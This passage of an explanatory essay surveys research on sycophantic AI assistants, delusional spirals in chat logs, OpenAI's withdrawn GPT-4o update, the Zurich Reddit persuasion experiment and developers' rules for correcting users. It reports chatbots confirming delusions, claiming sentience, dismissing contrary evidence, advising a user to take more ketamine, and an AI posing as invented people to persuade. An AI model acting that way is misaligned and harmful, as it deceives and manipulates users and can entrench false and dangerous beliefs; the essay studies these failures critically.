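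The two lines of research also seem to conflict on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps explain this. Participants gave an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47, but their ratings of an ordinary AI did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions. People may like the amount of agreement they already get, and object only when an assistant offers noticeably less or far more. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make their assistants either more or less sycophantic.

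### How agreement can feed on itself

Suppose a woman is 60 per cent sure that a food additive causes her headaches. She tells an assistant, and it agrees. She assumes that the assistant is three times as likely to agree if she is right as if she is wrong. Her odds of being right were 1.5 to 1, so they rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. If she raises the subject again and the assistant agrees again, her odds rise to 13.5 to 1, or 93 per cent.

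Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the assistant may not be. If it would have agreed whatever she said, its agreement is no evidence, and she should still be 60 per cent sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to respond equally warmly whether you suggest that films are getting longer or shorter.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, turned this idea into a formal model. A simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

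1. The user voices one of the two opinions. The surer she is of an opinion, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth and a 40 per cent chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. If it is being impartial, it picks one of the two facts at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make this up.
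4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report is weak evidence and multiplies her odds in favour of the claim it supports by only 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. But if she starts at 50 per cent and hears 12 more reports for a claim than against it, her odds rise to about 130 to 1 (1.5 to the power of 12), which makes her more than 99 per cent sure of it.

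Chandra and colleagues counted how often users became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds, in 10,000 simulated conversations for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic in just one reply out of ten, and in half of all conversations when it always was. (The researchers cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time.)

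When a user happens to voice a false idea, a sycophantic chatbot supports it. The user becomes surer of the idea and voices it more often, and so hears more support. False information alone does not explain the effect, because a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what users believed, misled fewer of them.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduces the problem but does not solve it, because the chatbot can still choose which true facts to mention. With two facts available in each round, there is a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) that at least one supports the falsehood, so a user who keeps voicing it can hear a true fact in its favour that often. Even if her claim were true, she would expect an impartial chatbot to give her a supporting fact in only 60 per cent of rounds.

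### Users who suspect flattery

Suspecting that an assistant is a flatterer should protect people from reading too much into its agreement. Suppose the woman with headaches thinks her assistant is equally likely to be honest or to agree with everything. An honest assistant, weighing fresh evidence each time, would agree 75 per cent of the time if she is right and 25 per cent if she is wrong. Her confidence should rise from 60 to 68 per cent after one agreement, and to 69 after two. But after ten agreements in a row it should fall back to 61, because an honest assistant would rarely agree so often and she can be fairly sure that hers is a flatterer.

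When Chandra and colleagues gave their simulated user this kind of suspicion, she was misled much less often. She could tell when a chatbot was flattering her most of the time. But one that was sycophantic in 10 to 50 per cent of its replies still misled her more often than an impartial chatbot did, because its honest replies made the sycophantic ones credible. A chatbot limited to true facts misled suspicious users more often than one that could make things up, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

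A perfect reasoner who understands the chatbot's possible strategies and reaches 99 per cent confidence should be wrong only about one time in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The simulation leaves out friends, doctors and newspapers, any of which might correct her. It shows that sycophancy can produce false certainty without faulty reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to people.

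Real people seem worse than the simulated user at turning suspicion into doubt. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI for eight rounds. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

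Compared with people who saw no banner, both groups trusted the AI less and thought it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they were not detectably less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to make amends. The warnings might still have had a small benefit, reducing people's conviction by as much as 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers had decided beforehand that anything above 0.15 would matter.

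One explanation is that people can't tell from a general warning which replies to discount. The woman with headaches would need to know whether the assistant would have agreed with the opposite claim. A banner doesn't show her this, but she could find out by asking about that claim in a new chat.

### Chat logs from people who reported delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had a Google model check all 391,562 messages for them.

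About half of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was conscious. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs, and attributed great importance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent. One user brought up articles and other people's accounts that contradicted the idea of a sentient AI, and the chatbot dismissed them. After a chatbot explained some physics wrongly, another user came to believe they had invented a way to see the future. One of the 19 died by suicide.

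Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages (the paper gives both over 70 per cent and over 80 per cent). But their definition includes summarising what the user has said, which chatbots did in 36.3 per cent of messages. A good counsellor does this too, so the figure does not mean that the chatbots endorsed a false belief most of the time. The labels are also imprecise, as human raters agreed with only 61 per cent of those the Google model assigned in a test sample.

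The study cannot show how common such episodes are, because it included only people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. It also had no logs from ordinary users, so it cannot show whether sycophancy was more frequent in these conversations than in harmless ones.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues used the same people's logs to test whether the chatbots merely echoed their users. A chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict what the user wrote next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, which should not happen if the chatbot was only echoing. A delusional message from a user had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer.

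The largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, a delusional message from the chatbot roughly tripled the odds that it would send another. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own messages. Once it has endorsed a delusion, it may therefore keep doing so to stay consistent with its earlier replies, even without further encouragement from the user.

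Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that one side's messages could predict the other's without influencing them. A turn towards mysticism in the conversation could make both sides' messages more delusional. The model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. An experiment would settle the question, but trying to give people delusions would be unethical.

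### How often conversations distort a user's view of reality

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, is the largest study of how often this happens in everyday use. It covers 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model graded the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. The top grade, "severe", meant that the assistant had confirmed a delusional belief or presented invented information.

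The model graded 0.076 per cent of conversations as severe, or about 1 in 1,300. It found signs in 0.048 per cent, or about 1 in 2,100, that the user had adopted a distorted view, such as thanking the assistant for opening their eyes or confronting a supposed conspirator. These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones.

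In the conversations graded moderate or severe, assistants validated what users already believed more often than they invented facts, which they rarely did. Some replied "CONFIRMED" to claims of surveillance or of being a prophet. Users typically asked for this validation and then built on it, so the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so training on such ratings may reward the behaviour.

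The true rates could be higher, because the first model wrongly removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people can adopt a false belief without saying so. They could also be lower, because a user who thanks the assistant for opening their eyes may have already believed the theory. Over 95 per cent of the AI's grades were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so a grade of "severe" could count as agreement with a human's "moderate". The study also counts conversations rather than people, and cannot track a user's beliefs across conversations.

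### The update that OpenAI withdrew, and two cases

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company writes that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to the company's focus on short-term feedback.

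The episode shows that a company can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic without intending to. It is weak evidence about delusions because the update was available for only a few days, while the best-known delusional episodes developed over weeks.

Chandra and colleagues summarise two of these, which *The New York Times* had reported. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He survived. The other man, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions continued. The warning banners similarly changed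 people's opinion of the AI without reducing its influence.

Such cases cannot show that a chatbot caused a delusion, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Torres was taking ketamine, which can itself disturb the sense of reality. Delusions also occur without chatbots, and Mehta and colleagues point out that radio and television shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them.

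Cases also cannot show how common the problem is. By the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, and media reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. But reporters and support groups hear mainly about conversations that went badly. Many other cases may go unreported, and some reported cases may have had little to do with AI.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, with vulnerable people seeking out agreement. Anthropic's finding that users ask for validation supports this, as does the preference for sycophantic chatbots in the political experiments. But even if vulnerability explains which users develop delusions, the chatbot's replies could still affect how firm the delusions become. A man who asks his friends to confirm that he is being watched will probably meet some doubt, whereas a chatbot that confirms it may turn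 a passing suspicion into a conviction.

Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable advice influenced people regardless of personality or background, which suggests that flattery affects not only a vulnerable few. However, feeling more certain that one is right in a quarrel is far milder than having a delusion, and an eight-round experiment cannot show whether longer exposure to agreeable advice would lead to one.

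### Three rounds and twelve thousand messages

The debunking dialogues about conspiracy theories lasted three rounds, or about six messages, and took around eight minutes. The typical conversation in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied was about twice as long, at 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Most of the 19 people had dozens or hundreds of conversations. The median participant exchanged 12,062 messages with chatbots, about 2,000 times as many as in a debunking dialogue.

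The effects found in short experiments cannot simply be multiplied to estimate the effects of long conversations. Each further agreement may influence the user less than the last if the user is growing suspicious, or more if the user has stopped listening to anyone else. Conversations may also be long partly because of what the chatbot writes. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. However, users who were already attached to the chatbot may have been more likely both to express such interest and to keep talking.

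It is also unclear whether a short debunking dialogue would help someone whose chatbot has agreed with them for months. Mehta and colleagues studied what happened after chatbots endorsed delusions, but not after chatbots refused or corrected them. Participants in the debunking experiments usually heard one case against their belief and then returned to their normal lives, whereas someone in a delusional episode could go straight back to the chatbot that agrees with them.

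## Rules and designs for assistants that disagree with users

How a chatbot replies to a mistaken user depends partly on choices its developer made before the conversation. Two leading developers publish these choices. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to help train its assistant, Claude. Both documents describe intended rather than measured behavior. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what the company's models do.

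### OpenAI's rules on mistaken users

OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024) included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and recommended telling a user who insisted that the Earth is flat that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary from the same year, argued that OpenAI should separate facts from values, since an assistant has done its job if accurate information changes someone's mind about a fact.

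OpenAI (2025) moved some way towards that view in the October 2025 edition, which recommends a new reply to the same user: "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" Under its rules, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge why someone holds a belief, but it should not change its position just to agree, and it should not tell white lies.

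In another version of the flat-Earth conversation, the user mentions in passing that the Earth is flat, and the model states the consensus and asks why they bring it up. The user replies that the horizon looks flat. The model agrees and explains that the Earth is too large for its curve to be obvious from the ground, then adds that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. This is a small debunking dialogue, but the model offers evidence only after the user shows an interest in discussing the subject.

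OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", the problem that the teachers' questions about brain myths exposed. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty here includes being truthful about uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

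In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition of the Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) rules out even white lies, such as pretending to like an unwanted gift. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", so it can phrase things kindly but not misleadingly. By default, it should also volunteer relevant information, though other considerations can outweigh this.

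In the same document, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, for instance by presenting balanced perspectives and being wary of promoting its own views. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This reticence is meant mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, and they want Claude to say so plainly when the evidence is clear.

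The honesty rules cover Claude's sincere statements, not role-play or a one-sided essay that a user has requested. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomes the strict standard but notes that many good people tell white lies more freely.

### Where the rules conflict

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec treats it as a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. A model could break that rule by giving only a list of snacks to the father who thinks sugar makes children unable to concentrate and asks which snacks to ban before homework. If it argued with him for three rounds, as the AI did in the conspiracy experiments, it would break another rule, that its intention should be "never to persuade the user".

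As a compromise, OpenAI assumes that users want to learn and to know the truth in the long run. The model should mention the error briefly and then respect the user's decision. The experiments suggest that an assistant may lose little effectiveness by not trying to persuade, because an AI instructed only to inform lowered conspiracy beliefs about as much as one instructed to persuade.

Under OpenAI's approach, a user who simply repeats that the Earth is flat is told only that scientists disagree, without the evidence. In the experiments on antisemitic theories and election fraud, telling people that a claim was false did much less to correct their beliefs than giving them reasons. OpenAI is therefore accepting a less effective correction in return for leaving the user alone. This seems reasonable for the shape of the Earth, where the error is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it is harder to defend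 if the user is about to refuse a medical treatment.

Users and developers can also change the rules. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override, so that a model does not drift towards the user's views without anyone noticing. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the model should argue against that view. If someone tires of hearing both sides, it should offer to frame things from their perspective, which is close to being sycophantic at the user's request.

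A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can tell the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. In its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden instructions. Users therefore need to know who runs an assistant as well as which model it uses.

### The argument for unrequested correction

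The case for correcting someone who has not asked rests on four premises:

1. If an assistant answers a request without questioning the belief behind it, the user may take its silence as agreement.
2. A user who thinks the assistant agrees is more likely to keep the belief and act on it.
3. Acting on a false belief can do harm.
4. A short correction costs the user only a few seconds.

If these are true, an assistant should point out clear errors by default.

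The first two premises are plausible but not well tested. Experiments have shown that when an assistant openly agrees with people, they become more certain that they are right in a quarrel and more certain of their political opinions. No known experiment has measured what happens when an assistant helps with a request without mentioning the mistake in it.

For some requests, an assistant can act like a librarian, who can find a reader a book on astrology without endorsing astrology. It can list the star signs and their dates, for example, without asserting anything false. But an assistant writes its own answers instead of handing over someone else's words. If the father asks how long a biscuit affects a child's concentration, any direct answer in minutes would assert that it does. The assistant would have to either correct him or say something untrue, so the honesty rules require it to correct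 him.

The third premise holds much better in some cases than in others. Someone with a false belief about the brain may spend an evening on pointless exercises, whereas someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds may take a drug that cannot help and can have side effects. The fourth premise is true of a single correction, but not when an assistant interrupts every request with one.

### Objections and replies

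One objection is that the model may be wrong. This matters more for unrequested corrections than for answers, because most of what users assume is true. Suppose users' messages contain 1,000 assumptions, of which 50 are false. A model that objects to 80 per cent of the false ones makes 40 good corrections. If it also objects to 4 per cent of the 950 true ones, it makes 38 bad corrections, so almost half of its corrections are mistaken.

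The model can instead object only when it is very sure. If it catches only 60 per cent of the false assumptions but objects to 0.5 per cent of the true ones, it makes 30 good corrections and about 5 bad ones. It misses more errors, but users have much better reason to listen when it does object. The right threshold depends on the stakes. A possible error about a drug dose is worth raising even if the model is only fairly sure, as long as it says how sure it is.

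Another objection is that the user didn't ask to be corrected. People have a right to use a tool without a lecture, and an assistant that corrects them may be assuming a wish to learn that they never mentioned. But people cannot ask for a correction to a mistake they have not noticed, and their request usually reveals a purpose. The father wants his child to concentrate, and advice based on a myth about sugar will not help. If he were writing a comic sketch about anxious parents, the truth about sugar would not matter to his purpose, and the assistant should just help with the sketch.

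The objection about scale is the hardest to answer. A friend who is wrong misleads a few people, but a widely used assistant can make the same mistake with everyone who raises the subject. In 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. An assistant trained on the textbooks of the time would have corrected anyone who suspected a bacterium, but later research showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. If an assistant corrects every user who has an unusual idea, fewer people may pursue the ideas that turn out to be right.

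An assistant that never objects would have effects on the same scale, however, because it would let the same popular myth pass in millions of conversations. A better protection is for the assistant to give its reasons and say how strong they are. Users can look for gaps in the evidence if they learn why doctors blame acid, but not if they hear only that doctors have settled the question.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary assistant brought people's views closer together. This was an improvement when the question had a correct answer. But some of the decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger, had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether greater agreement on them was good or bad.

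### Facts, values and claims that mix them

These objections are much weaker for settled facts than for contested values, and OpenAI and Anthropic both treat the two differently. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, models should answer factual questions with the position that has the best evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should give context and a range of views, without a verdict. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, so models should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

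Many real statements contain both a factual claim and an opinion. An American might write that the government should cut foreign aid because it takes up a quarter of the federal budget. The usual share has been around 1 per cent. An assistant can correct the figure and leave open whether 1 per cent is too much. The user may well still want cuts, since fact-checks change beliefs much more than they change feelings, but that would not mean the correction had failed.

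Some factual questions are also unsettled. Economists disagree about how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so an assistant that corrected someone on either side would overstate the evidence. It should describe the range of findings instead.

Accurate corrections can still steer people if the assistant chooses them unevenly. An assistant that always corrected exaggerated figures for foreign aid but never those for military spending would push users in one direction without making a false statement. Developers can test for this by giving the model pairs of messages with errors of similar size that favour opposite sides, and counting how often it corrects each.

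### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The need for consent became a public controversy in April 2025, when the moderators of a Reddit forum revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had been testing AI persuasion on its users. On the forum, r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without disclosing that AI had written them.

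In some comments, the model posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers also falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. The moderators complained to the university about the experiment, Reddit's chief legal officer called it deeply wrong and announced legal demands, and the university warned the lead researcher. The team decided not to publish the paper, so the result deserves little weight.

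The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the public needs to know how persuasive AI can be. Their critics could accept the last point and still object that the users had invited argument, but not profiling or false testimony. Someone moved by the story of an invented rape victim has changed their mind for a reason they could not check, which is manipulation by the test of inspectable reasons. Honesty also doesn't seem to make an AI much less persuasive, since conspiracy believers changed their minds even when they knew the AI's aim.

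Ordinary assistants fall between this experiment and the debunking studies, whose participants had agreed to take part. People who open a chatbot have agreed to hear its answers, but not to a sustained attempt to change their beliefs. As a compromise, an assistant could state a correction once and ask permission before arguing for it, as a counsellor does in motivational interviewing, but the most committed believers are probably the most likely to decline.

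### Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant

Asking questions may seem to avoid these difficulties, because it does not impose a conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose an AI that helps people make better moral decisions through conversation. They argue that an AI that makes moral decisions for people, or works out what they should do from their stated values, leaves them passive, whereas a Socratic assistant would improve their own reasoning.

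Besides asking questions, the assistant would supply relevant facts, clarify concepts, point out faulty logic, and warn people about influences on their judgment, such as tiredness. Suppose a woman thinks it is fine to boil lobsters alive because they feel nothing. The assistant might ask what would persuade her that an animal feels pain, describe the research on how crustaceans respond to injury, and ask whether this affects her view, but it would leave her to decide what to eat.

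This makes the proposal more promising than a chatbot like Chip, which could only ask questions. But Lara and Deckers's argument is philosophical, and they did not test an assistant on users.

The main objection is that questions can steer people as much as statements can. If a man is deciding whether to move his mother into a care home, an assistant can ask how he would feel if she fell at home alone, or how she would feel about leaving the house she has lived in for fifty years. Both questions are fair, but the first could push him toward the care home and the second away from it, and he may not notice the influence because the assistant has asserted nothing.

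Lara and Blanca Rodríguez-López returned to the problem in *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy* (2024), arguing that an assistant can influence people subtly without manipulating them if it remains open and neutral about the outcome. But choosing which question to ask first requires some idea of what matters, so complete neutrality may be impossible. In *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels instead propose several AI questioners, each trained in a different tradition of moral thought. The man would hear questions about duty from one and about happiness from another. This makes the steering easier to notice, though someone still has to choose the traditions.

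A newer proposal, Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, gives the adviser more freedom to answer. It offers draft text for a developer's rules, in which the AI is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". The AI should ask clarifying questions and point out options the user has overlooked, since people often see only two options when there are more. But if someone wants a recommendation and the AI knows enough about their situation, it should give one. Answering every request for advice with another question might be meant to respect users' autonomy, but it would ignore what they asked for.

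### Training a model to disagree when it should

Written rules do little if training still rewards agreement. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tested a remedy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They trained models on artificial examples in which a user gives an opinion about a claim, but the right answer does not depend on that opinion. Afterward, the models followed users' wrong opinions less often.

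A model trained to be less sycophantic may learn to ignore users altogether. A nurse who disputes an answer about an injection may know something the model doesn't. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found that models trained only to resist wrong arguments did worse at accepting right ones, and models trained only to accept right arguments did worse at resisting wrong ones. Training on a mixture of the two helped with both. This is direct evidence that a remedy for sycophancy can cause overcorrection, and that balanced examples can reduce it.

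Changing a model's instructions takes less work than training it. In Richter and colleagues' study, this helped models point out brain myths, but the study could not measure how much it also made them overcorrect.

OpenAI has begun to publish its own tests of how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). It reports broad improvement over time, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests use a small number of example scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. They can reveal a rule that a model often breaks, but a good estimate of how often it wrongly corrects people would need many more examples, including plenty in which the user is right.

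### Four replies to one mistake

Suppose a user writes that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, and adds that some patients live normally after losing a large part of theirs. An assistant could reply in at least four ways:

- Agreement: "Yes, it's amazing how much of the brain we leave unused! Imagine what you could do with the other 90 per cent."
- Flat contradiction: "That is false. People use all of their brains."
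- Questions only: "How sure are you, from 0 to 100? If 90 per cent of the brain did nothing, what would you expect to happen when a stroke damaged that part?"
- Acknowledgement, evidence and a question: "You're right that some people recover remarkably well. That is partly because other areas can take over some of the lost work, not because the lost part was idle. Scans show activity throughout the brain, and even a small stroke can take away someone's speech. How does that fit with what you had read?"

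The agreeable reply is the worst for accuracy, but the user might well rate it highly, as people did in the experiments on personal conflicts.

The flat contradiction is true and takes two seconds to read, which may be all that someone checking a quiz answer wants. But it gives the user no reason to believe the assistant over what they read before, and it doesn't explain why the patients recover. People are likely to keep a false belief after a bare denial if the belief still explains something, as with the waterworks in the memory experiments.

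The question about strokes is good, and a user who knows how much damage a small stroke can do might refute the myth without help. But the question doesn't help a user who lacks this knowledge, which may be why Socratic questions did not detectably improve accuracy in the trivia experiment. Asking for a number also doesn't help the user here unless the assistant follows up on the answer.

The fourth reply has the most support overall, but experiments support only some of the choices in it. The table separates these choices from those that rest on judgment.

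| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Disagree | Supported: agreeable chatbots made people surer of themselves |
| Give evidence | Supported: without facts or arguments, the AI lost most of its effect on conspiracy beliefs |
| Address the recovering patients | Partly supported: dialogue beat a textbook passage on psychology myths, but nobody compared it with a direct, generic refutation |
| Keep the reply short | Partly supported: shorter replies worked as well on conspiracy beliefs, but still totalled nearly 600 words |
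| Begin by acknowledging what is right | Judgment: rapport had no detectable effect on belief |
| End with an open question | Judgment: one tailored message kept about four-fifths of the dialogue's effect |

The assistant should still acknowledge in a sentence that the user's fact about recovery is true, because honesty requires it. The acknowledgement should cover only that fact, so that it does not seem to confirm the myth.

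The closing question lets the user object or change the subject, and may bring out a reason the assistant has not yet addressed. If the user replies that they still think most of the brain is idle and would rather move on, the assistant should drop the subject, as both OpenAI's rules and ordinary courtesy recommend.
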